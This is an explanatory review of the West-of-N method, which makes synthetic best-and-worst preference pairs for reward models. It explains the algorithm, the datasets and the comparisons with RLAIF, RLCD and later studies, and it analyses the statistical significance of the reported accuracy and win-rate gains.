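# West-of-N: how much best-and-worst synthetic preference pairs improved reward models

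## How West-of-N builds preference pairs and how it was tested

West-of-N is a method for adding synthetic preference pairs to the training data of a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. For each prompt, the language model writes N responses, and an existing preference model picks the best and worst to form a new pair. The name combines "Best-of-N" and "Worst-of-N".

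Pace, Mallinson and colleagues introduced the method in *West-of-N* in January 2024. Alizée Pace did the work as a Google intern during her doctorate at ETH Zurich, and her four co-authors were Google researchers. Her doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), is about models of decision-making, mostly medical. The team presented *West-of-N* as a poster at "Navigating and Addressing Data Problems for Foundation Models", a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024. In October 2024 they revised the paper, adding a dataset and a second type of model.

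### Reward models

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a language model on examples of good responses, which yields an SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). To improve it further, they need a way to tell which of its responses are better, but nobody has a formula for the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's comparisons instead. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters choose the better of two summaries of the same post, and the researchers train a reward model to predict those choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), then adjusts the language model, or "policy", to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

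The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write s for the score that the reward model gives a response y to a prompt x. Of the two responses in a pair, y₊ is the one the rater preferred, with score s₊, and y₋ is the other, with score s₋. The probability of that preference is

P(y₊ ≻ y₋ | x) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)) = σ(s₊ − s₋),

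where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimizes the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋).

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model orders in agreement with the label by one point, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders against the label by one point. Pairs ordered against the label therefore change the model most, which helps when the label is right but moves the model away from the correct ordering when the label is wrong.

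During PPO, Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)), from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the policy π drifts from the SFT model. They use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training. Most human preference data has a weakness related to this second problem, because raters often compare responses written by some other model, while the reward model will have to score responses from the policy being trained ("on-policy" responses). Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect. West-of-N tries to produce more on-policy pairs without more human labeling.

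### The algorithm

West-of-N requires a policy, a set of labelled preference pairs and a set of unlabelled prompts. It is a form of self-training, an old technique in which a teacher model trained on labelled data generates labels for unlabelled data, and a student model then trains on both.

**The teacher (or base model)** learns from the labelled pairs. Pace and colleagues made it a pairwise model, which reads two responses side by side and outputs "A" or "B". They took the format from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). *SLiC-HF* compared a pairwise model with a pointwise model, which sees one response at a time, training both on Reddit summaries with the same 11-billion-parameter network. The pairwise model agreed with raters on 73.23% of validation pairs, and the pointwise model on 71.34%. A pairwise model cannot easily supply the reward for PPO, which needs a score for a single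 response, but a teacher only has to label pairs.

The policy generates N responses to each unlabelled prompt, 64 in the main experiments, at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls randomness, and a value below 1 favours more likely words.) The policy is normally the SFT model, though Pace and colleagues also tried repeating the procedure with a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

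West-of-N aims to pair the best and worst responses in the pool, meaning the yᵢ and yⱼ for which the teacher's probability P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ | x) is highest. A pointwise teacher scores all N responses, and the highest and lowest scorers form the pair. A pairwise teacher would have to compare every response with every other, which takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons per prompt for N = 64.

An elimination tournament avoids most of that work. Zhao and colleagues had used one to find the best response, which takes N − 1 comparisons. Pace and colleagues extend it to find the worst response too. They first compare the 64 responses in 32 random pairs. The 32 winners then go through rounds of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 comparisons, with the winner of each comparison advancing, until only the best response remains. The 32 losers go through the same number of rounds, but the loser of each comparison advances, until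 only the worst remains. Each of these two brackets takes 31 comparisons, so the total is 32 + 31 + 31 = 94, or 3N/2 − 2 in general.

Half of the Reddit comparisons is about 32,000. If each supplies one prompt, the policy has to write about two million summaries and the teacher has to make about three million comparisons, rather than the 65 million needed to compare every pair. But the result is approximate, because a pairwise model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then the random draw of the first round can affect which response wins.

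With N = 2, West-of-N reduces to ordinary self-training, in which the teacher must label whichever two responses are sampled and will get many wrong when they are close in quality. The best and worst of 64 responses should differ much more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly. Pace and colleagues support this intuition with a bound on labelling errors that depends on the teacher's accuracy. This step adds no new human judgment, so the new pairs will also lack whatever the raters cared about that the teacher failed to learn.

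Two optional filters remove some of the new pairs. One keeps only the pairs whose order the teacher predicts with the most confidence. The other keeps only pairs whose two responses are likely under the policy, measured by the sum of their log-probabilities, because the highest- and lowest-scored responses in a large pool can be unusual. The researchers set both cut-offs by performance on validation data.

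The student learns from equal parts original pairs and West-of-N pairs. It has to be pointwise because PPO will use it. Following Zhao and colleagues, the pointwise models in the experiments read a prompt with one response and learn to output "good" or "bad", which differs slightly from the textbook loss above. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the probability of "good" is the score.

### Data, models and the split

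The January version used two sources of human preferences. For one of them, the Reddit TL;DR dataset, Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by its poster, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The compared summaries came from sources including successive versions of OpenAI's policy, baseline models and the posters themselves, but not from the model that Pace and colleagues wanted to improve.

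The other source is the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so a reward model should prefer the reply they did not choose. Bai and colleagues list 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Pace and colleagues treat the two sets as separate datasets, each with its own reward models.

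For all of these datasets, both the policy and the reward models were T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The October revision added *UltraFeedback* (2023), a set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models, scored by GPT-4 rather than people. For each prompt, Pace and colleagues paired the response that had the highest overall score with one of the other three, chosen at random. They ran this experiment on Gemma 2B, a much smaller Google model, to test whether the method also works with a different network and with labels from an AI.

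The team trained the SFT models on the human-written summaries for TL;DR and on the preferred responses for the other datasets. It then trained each reward model for 20,000 steps in batches of eight and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

The researchers split the human-labeled pairs in half and trained the teacher on one half. From the other half, West-of-N used only the prompts and generated its own responses and labels. Because that half also has human labels, the researchers could train a reward model on them too and compare the synthetic pairs with the human pairs they replaced. The paper's two baselines are HF50%, which uses half of the human data, and HF100%, which uses all of it.

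### The rival synthetic data

Pace and colleagues also compared West-of-N with two existing ways to make preference pairs without human labels. One was RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a prompted language model replaces the human rater. They used PaLM 2 Bison, an instruction-tuned Google model, to label the response pairs already in the human datasets, with prompts taken from earlier work on RLAIF.

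RLCD, or reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, creates preference pairs without a labelling step. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLCD* that two responses to the same prompt are often so similar in quality that noise in an AI labeller's judgements hides the difference. They therefore prompt the model twice, once for a response with the desired quality and once for its opposite, for instance by inserting "harmless" in one prompt and "harmful" in the other, and automatically treat the first response as preferred. West-of-N addresses a similar problem by selecting the best and worst responses from a large pool generated from one unaltered prompt. The drawback of RLCD is that its responses follow instructions the policy will not see in use, so they may differ from those the reward model later has to score.

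For the Anthropic data, Pace and colleagues used preference pairs that Yang and colleagues had generated with LLaMA models and released. For TL;DR, they made their own by asking PaLM 2 Bison for short summaries, using an adjective drawn at random from ten pairs of opposed adjectives, such as coherent and incoherent or accurate and inaccurate. Their own T5 summarizer could not have done this because it had never learned to follow such instructions.

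Both kinds of data were used in training alongside the human half, because West-of-N needs some initial labels and comparing it with methods that used only synthetic data would have given it an unfair advantage.

| Reward model | First half of the data | Second half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | Human-labelled pairs | Unused |
| Full-data baseline | Human-labelled pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
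| With West-of-N | Human-labelled pairs | Same prompts; best and worst of 64 new responses |
| With RLAIF | Human-labelled pairs | Same prompts and responses; labels from PaLM 2 Bison |
| With RLCD | Human-labelled pairs | TL;DR: same prompts, contrasting responses from PaLM 2 Bison. Anthropic: Yang and colleagues' released pairs |

The RLAIF model differs from the full-data baseline only in who labelled the second half of the data. The West-of-N model differs from the baseline in both the labels and the responses, so either could explain a gap between them. Every reward model in the table is pointwise, but only the West-of-N model learned from a pairwise teacher, so some of any advantage may come from the teacher's format rather than from choosing the best and worst responses.

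### Three measures

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of unseen preference pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the raters did. Guessing gives 50%, and even the best model would score well below 100% because people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and that the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The TL;DR raters also recorded how confident they were, so Pace and colleagues separately report accuracy on that dataset's high-confidence pairs.

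A reward model could do well on this test and still guide the policy poorly, because other models wrote most of the responses in the test pairs. The *best-of-64 win rate* is closer to actual use. The SFT model writes 64 responses to a new prompt, the reward model selects the one it scores highest, and a judge compares that response with a single ordinary response from the SFT model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the selected response, so 50% would mean that selection brought no improvement. Pace and colleagues use it as a proxy that takes less compute than the third measure, the *win rate after PPO*, which replaces the selected response with one from a policy trained against the reward model. They ran PPO for 10,000 steps with β = 0.05 and kept the checkpoint that the reward model under test scored highest on validation prompts. The January paper reports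 the win rate after PPO only for TL;DR.

If the reward model were also the judge, it would give high scores to responses that exploit its own errors, so Pace and colleagues used two other models as judges. The Autorater is a separate pairwise model, built on the smaller T5-Large network and trained on the human test data. The second judge, GPT-4, was given a few worked examples and compared each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. Each win rate is an average over 1,000 prompts, so a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

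## Accuracy on held-out preferences, against more human labels and other synthetic data

West-of-N raised held-out accuracy on all three human-labelled datasets, by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points over a reward model trained on the same half of the human data. The other half of the human labels added no more than that on any of them. Pace and colleagues printed the figures in the January version of the paper (all in percent):

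| Reward model | TL;DR | TL;DR, high-confidence pairs | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | 70.9 | 78.0 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| With RLAIF | 71.1 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| With RLCD | 68.8 | 75.3 | 65.6 | 72.1 |
| Full-data baseline | 71.6 | 78.4 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| With West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 72.3 |

For the October revision, Pace and colleagues redrew these results as a bar chart. An appendix table repeats the TL;DR figures for the half-data baseline and West-of-N, unchanged.

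### Against more human labels

Doubling the human data improved accuracy by 0.7 points on TL;DR, 0.6 on Helpful and 2.1 on Harmless. Adding West-of-N pairs instead improved it by 1.6, 1.2 and 2.1 points, about twice the gain from human data on TL;DR and Helpful and the same gain on Harmless. On the TL;DR pairs where raters were most confident, the gap was wider, with gains of 1.7 points from West-of-N and 0.4 from the extra human labels.

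All of these gains are small in absolute terms. The half-data model misordered 29.1% of the TL;DR test pairs. West-of-N removed about one in 18 of those errors, and adding more human labels removed about one in 42.

Pace and colleagues write that West-of-N gives an increase of up to about 2.3%, compared with the roughly 1% that Stiennon and colleagues found from doubling the training data. No dataset in the table shows a gain of 2.3 percentage points, but the figure matches the relative gain on TL;DR (1.6 / 70.9 = 2.26%). The January version of the paper gives 2.2%. Doubling the human data produced a relative gain of 1.0% (0.7 / 70.9), so the ratio between the two figures is right, but anyone who reads 2.3% as percentage points will overstate the gain by more than 40%. "Up to" is also wrong if it covers all the datasets, because the relative gain on Harmless was 3.0%.

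Synthetic pairs were more useful than human ones. Pace and colleagues think the likely reason is that the human pairs are off-policy, so extra human labels improve the reward model's accuracy on text that the policy seldom produces.

This may well matter when the reward model has to judge the policy's own responses, but it does not explain the accuracy figures. The test pairs come from the same human datasets, so they are also off-policy, and extra human pairs should have an advantage on them. West-of-N still achieved higher accuracy on TL;DR and Helpful. Cleaner labels could explain this, as could the pairwise format of the teacher that supplied them.

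### Against RLAIF and RLCD

RLAIF data, which PaLM 2 Bison labeled, raised accuracy by 0.2 points on TL;DR and 0.6 on Helpful, but lowered it by 0.3 on Harmless. Human raters' labels for the same pairs were equally useful on Helpful and more useful on TL;DR, and they raised accuracy on Harmless by 2.1 points. Pace and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 Bison could not always recognize harmful content as well as people can.

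The RLCD results vary more, with changes of −2.1 points on TL;DR, +0.1 on Helpful and +1.9 on Harmless. Pace and colleagues again cite off-policy responses as the explanation, but this fits poorly with the Harmless result. LLaMA models wrote those RLCD pairs, so the pairs were off-policy for T5, yet training on them came within 0.2 points of both West-of-N and the human labels. The TL;DR pairs may have failed because a summary written on request to be "nonsensical" or "untrue" probably has much cruder faults than those that separate two ordinary summaries. Learning to spot such faults would then teach the reward model little about the test pairs.

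West-of-N beat the better of the two alternatives by a large margin only on TL;DR, where it led by 1.4 points. Its lead was 0.6 points on Helpful and 0.2 on Harmless.

### How much could be chance

Pace and colleagues report one figure per reward model, with no error bars and no mention of repeat runs with different random seeds. This may be because each model took about a day to train.

The error from the choice of test pairs is easier to estimate. If two reward models score the same n pairs, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about √(d/n). Pace and colleagues report neither n nor d, so these estimates rest on guesses. If the Anthropic test sets hold about 5% of the data, they contain roughly 6,000 helpfulness pairs and 2,500 harmlessness pairs. With d at 15%, the standard errors would be 0.5 and 0.8 percentage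 points. For TL;DR, even a test set of 10,000 pairs would give 0.4 points.

On these assumptions, the gains over the half-data baseline are between two and four standard errors, so chance variation in the test sample is unlikely to explain them. The gains over the full-data baseline are less certain, at a little over two standard errors on TL;DR, about one on Helpful and zero on Harmless. The data therefore support the claim that West-of-N pairs were about as useful as the same number of human pairs, but the evidence that they were more useful comes mainly from TL;DR. Variation between training runs would add to these standard errors by an unknown amount.

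### The pairwise teacher

A bigger problem with the comparison is that only the West-of-N models had pairwise teachers. Without any synthetic data, these teachers reached 72.5% on TL;DR, 66.9% on Helpful and 71.4% on Harmless, which is 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 points better than pointwise models trained on the same half of the human data.

The West-of-N students were level with their teachers on TL;DR, 0.2 points below them on Helpful and 0.9 above on Harmless. On TL;DR and Helpful, the students may therefore only have recovered what a pairwise model can already learn from half of the labels. That is still useful for PPO, but the full-data baseline had no help from a pairwise model.

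A fairer baseline would be a pointwise student of a pairwise model trained on *all* of the human data, but Pace and colleagues do not report one. The nearest available figure is from Zhao and colleagues, whose pairwise model reached 73.23% on TL;DR, 0.7 points above the West-of-N student, although figures from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

The student also needed the widely separated pairs, so the teacher's format cannot be the whole explanation. When the teacher only labelled two random responses per prompt, the student's accuracy on TL;DR fell to 70.2%, below the half-data baseline, and pairing the best response with a random one gave 69.5%. If all of the gain came from the teacher's better judgment, some of it should have appeared in these runs too. Pace and colleagues also report that a pairwise teacher gave greater gains than a pointwise one, which implies that West-of-N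 gives some gain even with a pointwise teacher. The Harmless student's lead over its own teacher supports the same conclusion, but it is only about one standard error.

Both things probably contributed, in proportions that these experiments cannot settle.

### UltraFeedback

GPT-4 supplied the labels for the Gemma 2B run on UltraFeedback, so held-out accuracy there measures agreement with GPT-4, and the run does not test how West-of-N pairs compare with human-labeled ones. Pace and colleagues report that West-of-N improved this reward model too, as it did on TL;DR when the initial labels were synthetic. They show the size of the improvement only in a bar chart and do not give the number in the text.

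### A test by a rival team

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team, mostly at Google, used West-of-N as a baseline and found much less benefit from it. Their ICLR 2025 workshop paper, *RMBoost*, proposes another way of making preference pairs. A language model writes one response, and a second prompt tells it to make that response better or worse on listed qualities, such as accuracy or coverage. The pair is labelled according to which change the prompt requested.

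They compared RMBoost with RLAIF, West-of-N and RLCD on three datasets: TL;DR, UltraFeedback and QA Feedback, which has long answers to questions based on Wikipedia passages. A large Google model, PaLM 2-L, generated the synthetic data. Four smaller models served as reward models, and each learned from the real data alone, from synthetic data alone, and from a mixture in which synthetic pairs typically made up 30% to 50%. The table gives the accuracies for real data and for the mixtures, in percent:

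| Dataset | Reward model | Real only | With RLAIF | With West-of-N | With RLCD | With RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | Gemini-Nano-1 | 63.67 | 61.33 | 60.94 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| QA Feedback | Gemini-Nano-2 | 67.58 | 65.23 | 65.63 | 66.80 | 68.36 |
| QA Feedback | PaLM 2-XXS | 70.31 | 64.06 | 67.17 | 70.31 | 75.00 |
| QA Feedback | Gemma 2B | 60.05 | 56.64 | 57.03 | 60.55 | 61.47 |
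| UltraFeedback | Gemini-Nano-1 | 79.69 | 76.17 | 88.28 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemini-Nano-2 | 92.97 | 89.06 | 90.63 | 93.75 | 94.14 |
| UltraFeedback | PaLM 2-XXS | 90.63 | 89.56 | 92.97 | 93.75 | 93.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 86.28 | 82.81 | 85.94 | 87.50 | 87.88 |
| TL;DR | Gemini-Nano-1 | 74.61 | 73.83 | 75.00 | 76.56 | 77.34 |
| TL;DR | Gemini-Nano-2 | 80.47 | 79.69 | 80.08 | 81.26 | 82.81 |
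| TL;DR | PaLM 2-XXS | 71.48 | 70.31 | 71.09 | 72.27 | 72.66 |
| TL;DR | Gemma 2B | 70.69 | 67.67 | 70.70 | 71.48 | 71.53 |

Adding West-of-N pairs to the real data raised accuracy in four of the twelve cases, and one of those gains was 0.01 points. It lowered accuracy for every reward model on QA Feedback, by 2.0 to 3.1 points. The one large gain was 8.6 points, for Gemini-Nano-1 on UltraFeedback, where its baseline was oddly weak. The other reward models scored 7 to 13 points higher with the same real data, and RLCD and RMBoost pairs raised Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy more than West-of-N pairs did.

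West-of-N beat RLAIF in eleven of twelve cases, consistent with Pace and colleagues' results, but lost to RLCD in all twelve, contrary to their results. With synthetic data alone, it always beat RLAIF, always lost to RLCD, and never matched the real data.

Several features of the experiment put West-of-N at a disadvantage. The real-data baseline used the full training set instead of half of it, which left less room for improvement (although RMBoost still improved on it in every case). The reward models later had to score responses from a policy other than PaLM 2-L, so West-of-N lost the benefit of on-policy responses. Shen and colleagues do not give N when they describe the method, and they describe its teacher as a reward model distilled from a language model's labels. The main teachers in the original experiments learned from human labels, so if Shen and colleagues built theirs as described,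 it was different and possibly weaker. They were also proposing RMBoost as a competing method, and they wrote detailed prompts for it and filtered out about a quarter of its pairs.

The accuracies may also be noisier than the test set sizes suggest. Shen and colleagues list 1,272 test pairs for QA Feedback, 4,239 for UltraFeedback and 83,629 for TL;DR. But 23 of the 24 accuracies they report for West-of-N, with and without real data, match multiples of 1/256 rounded to two decimals. For example, 75.00% is 192/256 and 88.28% is 226/256. This suggests that they scored the models on samples of 256 pairs. If so, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.4 points (again taking d as 15%), and most of the individual comparisons in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. West-of-N's loss to RLCD in all twelve comparisons is harder to dismiss, but those comparisons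 share three datasets and are far from independent.

The closest test to a direct replication used Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, a combination added to the West-of-N paper in October. Pace and colleagues found an improvement, while Shen and colleagues found a drop of 0.34 points. But Shen and colleagues built their pairs differently, always matching the best response with the worst instead of a random one and requiring their scores to differ by at least 1.5 points.

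Shen and colleagues also ran a best-of-9 test. The SFT model wrote nine responses to each prompt, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a Gemini-Pro model trained on the original preference data compared the selections. RMBoost's selection won between 60.3% and 80.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and the method it was compared with. Against West-of-N, it appears to have won about 72% of the time on QA Feedback, 78% on UltraFeedback and 74% on TL;DR. Every comparison involved RMBoost, so the test cannot show whether West-of-N data was better than no synthetic data.

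### Later evidence on human and synthetic labels

Human preferences are still useful even with newer labelling models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on 45,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and on 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. The human pairs alone gave a lower test loss than the synthetic pairs alone, and adding the synthetic pairs to the human ones did not help. The mixture gave the best results only after the researchers learned a separate weight for each training example, using a small set of high-quality preferences as the target. Gemini labelled existing responses, as in RLAIF, so the study did not test best-and-worst selection. It does suggest that deciding which synthetic pairs to trust can matter more than having many of them, and West-of-N's confidence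 filter is a crude way to decide.

When human labels are very scarce, the source of the synthetic labels seems to matter a lot. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human pairs from the Anthropic data or from TL;DR and enlarged each set up to eightfold. Their method generates numerical representations of responses instead of text, but they also tested ordinary text pairs. To measure the results, they used a separate, stronger reward model to score the best of 16 responses.

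When an existing, well-trained reward model did the labelling, enlarging the dataset eightfold raised that score from 1.49 to 1.93 on the Anthropic data and from 0.69 to 1.23 on TL;DR. When the reward model being trained ranked the new responses itself, the scores reached only 1.63 and 0.75. Tao and colleagues did not test West-of-N, but its teacher is similar to the self-ranking model, because its only information about the raters' preferences comes from the initial labels.

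## Results in best-of-64 selection and reinforcement learning

In best-of-64 selection and reinforcement learning, the West-of-N reward model had a higher win rate than the half-data baseline in all eight comparisons. Against the full-data baseline, its win rate was higher in five comparisons and lower in three, but all eight differences could be due to chance.

### The judges

Held-out accuracy gives every test pair equal weight, while best-of-64 selection depends on which response the reward model ranks first. If a reward model badly overrates one response in a hundred, its accuracy barely drops, but 47% of pools of 64 will contain such a response, which will probably be selected. PPO can do more damage because it trains the policy to write more of whatever the reward model overrates.

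If the same reward model were used to select and evaluate responses, the highest-scoring of 64 responses should beat a 65th from the same policy 64 times in 65, a win rate of 98.5%, even if the scores were random. Pace and colleagues criticize Zhao and colleagues for evaluating responses in this way.

On the training sets, which it had not seen, the Autorater agrees with human raters on 71.3% of TL;DR pairs, 64.5% of Helpful pairs and 70.0% of Harmless pairs. If its mistakes were random and equally common on every pair, no TL;DR win rate could exceed 71.3%. The actual rates reach 90%, so either the pairs behind these win rates are much easier to judge than the human dataset's, or the Autorater shares some of the reward models' biases. Both seem likely, the second because the Autorater and the reward models are all T5 networks that learned from the same kind of human comparisons.

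GPT-4 is set up differently from the other judge. Its worked examples each include a short explanation, and it can answer "same". Its answers are averaged over both orders of the responses, which pulls the win rate towards 50% when the answers for the two orders conflict. The two judges' percentages are therefore not on the same scale, and the useful comparisons are between reward models under the same judge. No people judged the responses.

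### Summaries

The TL;DR win rates against the SFT model, in percent, were:

| Reward model | Best-of-64, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 | After PPO, Autorater | After PPO, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | 85.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| With RLAIF | 88.3 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 68.8 |
| With RLCD | 86.8 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| Full-data baseline | 89.7 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| With West-of-N | 90.4 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

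West-of-N has the highest figure in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. The standard error of a single win rate p, √(p(1 − p)/1,000), falls from 1.4 points at 75% to 0.9 points at 90%. The difference between two win rates has a larger standard error, here between 1.3 and 2.1 points, because both rates are uncertain. It should therefore be about 3 or 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This calculation assumes that the two results are independent, but if every reward model was tested on the same prompts, as seems likely, the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

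Reading across the table, West-of-N beats the half-data baseline by 5.2, 2.2, 2.9 and 1.7 points, but only the first lead is more than twice the standard error of the difference. It beats the full-data baseline by 0.7, 1.3, 1.9 and 0.3 points, and none of these leads is close to twice the standard error.

Even the 5.2-point gain is slightly uncertain, because Pace and colleagues give the half-data baseline's Autorater win rate as 85.2% in their main comparison and 86.1% in two other tables, without explaining the difference. The higher figure would reduce the gain to 4.3 points, still about three standard errors.

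Best-of-64 selection gave higher win rates than PPO for all five reward models, by 3 to 9 points. It also takes much more compute to use, since the policy has to generate 64 responses to every prompt. Selection can make a given response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. PPO penalizes drift from the SFT model but doesn't cap it this way, so errors in the reward model can do more harm.

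That may explain the results for the other synthetic data. According to the Autorater, RLAIF and RLCD data raised the best-of-64 win rate by 3.1 and 1.6 points, respectively, but lowered the win rate after PPO by 1.0 and 4.0 points, while West-of-N data raised both win rates. Anyone using best-of-64 selection as a proxy for PPO would therefore have favored RLAIF and RLCD data, though neither helped after PPO.

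### Dialogue

For the Anthropic datasets, the paper gives only best-of-64 win rates (in percent):

| Reward model | Helpful, Autorater | Helpful, GPT-4 | Harmless, Autorater | Harmless, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | 73.4 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 72.3 |
| With RLAIF | 68.7 | 80.5 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| With RLCD | 70.0 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| Full-data baseline | 74.2 | 81.6 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
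| With West-of-N | 73.8 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The full human data beat West-of-N in three of these four comparisons, by less than a point each time. West-of-N's largest gain in the main comparison was on Harmless, where it raised the GPT-4 win rate by 9.5 points over the half-data baseline, about five standard errors. Its gains of 3.4 points on Helpful (GPT-4) and 3.2 on Harmless (Autorater) are suggestive, but the 0.4-point gain on Helpful (Autorater) could easily be noise.

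West-of-N beat RLAIF and RLCD in every column of both tables. The widest margins were over RLAIF on Harmless, at 12.5 and 14.6 points. On Helpful, adding RLAIF lowered the win rate by 4.7 points when the Autorater judged and raised it by 3.0 when GPT-4 did. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be biased towards responses chosen with AI feedback. They had used PaLM 2 to label the RLAIF pairs so that the labeller and the judge would be different models, but two large language models may still favour similar responses.

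### Direct comparisons between policies

All of these win rates are against the SFT model. In the October revision, Pace and colleagues also directly compared the TL;DR policies trained with the full-data, RLAIF and West-of-N reward models. GPT-4 judged each pair of summaries in both orders on 1,000 test prompts, and a pair counted as a draw if its preference changed with the order. They report that the West-of-N policy did better than either of the others, but show the wins, draws and losses only in a chart.

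The earlier win rates predict close contests. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two policies that beat the same opponent 70.9% and 70.6% of the time should split their direct contests 50.4 to 49.6. For the first policy against the RLAIF policy, which won 68.8% of the time, the predicted split is 52.5 to 47.5. The standard error of an even split over 1,000 prompts is about 1.6 points (less if there are many draws), so a win of the predicted size over the full-data policy would be well within sampling error. The direct test also used the same judge and the same policies, so it does not show whether a second training run would give the same order.

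### A second round

When Meta developed Llama 2, it repeatedly collected new human preferences on responses from its latest policy and used them to update the reward model. Pace and colleagues tried a version of this without new human labels. The policy already trained with PPO wrote the new responses, and the first-round student took over as teacher. The second student again learned from equal parts human and West-of-N pairs. The TL;DR results, in percent, were:

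| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy, high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | 70.9 | 78.0 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| One round of West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| Two rounds of West-of-N | 71.5 | 78.4 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

Held-out accuracy fell by one point, which cancelled more than half of the first round's gain, while the GPT-4 win rate rose by 5.8 points, about three standard errors. Choosing between the two students by held-out accuracy would therefore have kept the one with the lower win rate.

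Pace and colleagues conclude that the second round made the reward model better on the policy's own high-reward responses but less accurate on the off-policy pairs in the accuracy test. This is plausible. The first- and second-round teachers were both 72.5% accurate, so a less accurate teacher is not the obvious reason for the drop. But the Autorater win rate rose by only 0.8 points, well within its error, perhaps because there was little room left above 90%. According to the paper's general description of the test, the SFT model wrote the 64 candidates, but if the improved policy wrote them in this round, part of the gain came from the policy rather than the reward model.

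The researchers stopped after two rounds and did not report a policy trained against the second student. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives some idea of what more rounds might do. In simulations with a "gold-standard" reward model, the harm from optimizing an imperfect reward model shrank over successive rounds, but the improvements began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach. West-of-N could level off sooner, because its later rounds add no outside judgments to correct the teacher.

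### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Across the five TL;DR reward models, held-out accuracy has a correlation of 0.97 with the Autorater's win rate after PPO and 0.72 with GPT-4's. Best-of-64 win rates predict these less well, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.57. There are only five data points, RLCD's low accuracy accounts for much of the pattern, and the Autorater was trained on the same pairs that the accuracy test uses. Still, these results do not support dropping accuracy in favour of best-of-64.

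On Harmless, accuracy predicted win rates poorly. The RLCD and full-data models differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy but by 9.4 points in best-of-64 win rate as judged by GPT-4. RLAIF data lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but the Autorater's win rate by 9.3 points.

A larger study found that accuracy does predict best-of-N results well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark that requires picking the one correct response out of four. They then used each model to select the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark scores and best-of-16 scores had a correlation of 0.87.

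Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link between benchmark score and policy quality for PPO, which they ran with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores went with worse policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, as long as the reward model and policy shared a model lineage and were trained on similar kinds of prompts. Policies did much worse when either differed. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy. West-of-N had the advantage of using T5-XXL as both policy and reward model. But its gain of 1.6 points on TL;DR doesn't guarantee a better policy, since a range of almost 19 points can make little difference after PPO, although the two accuracy scales are not directly comparable.

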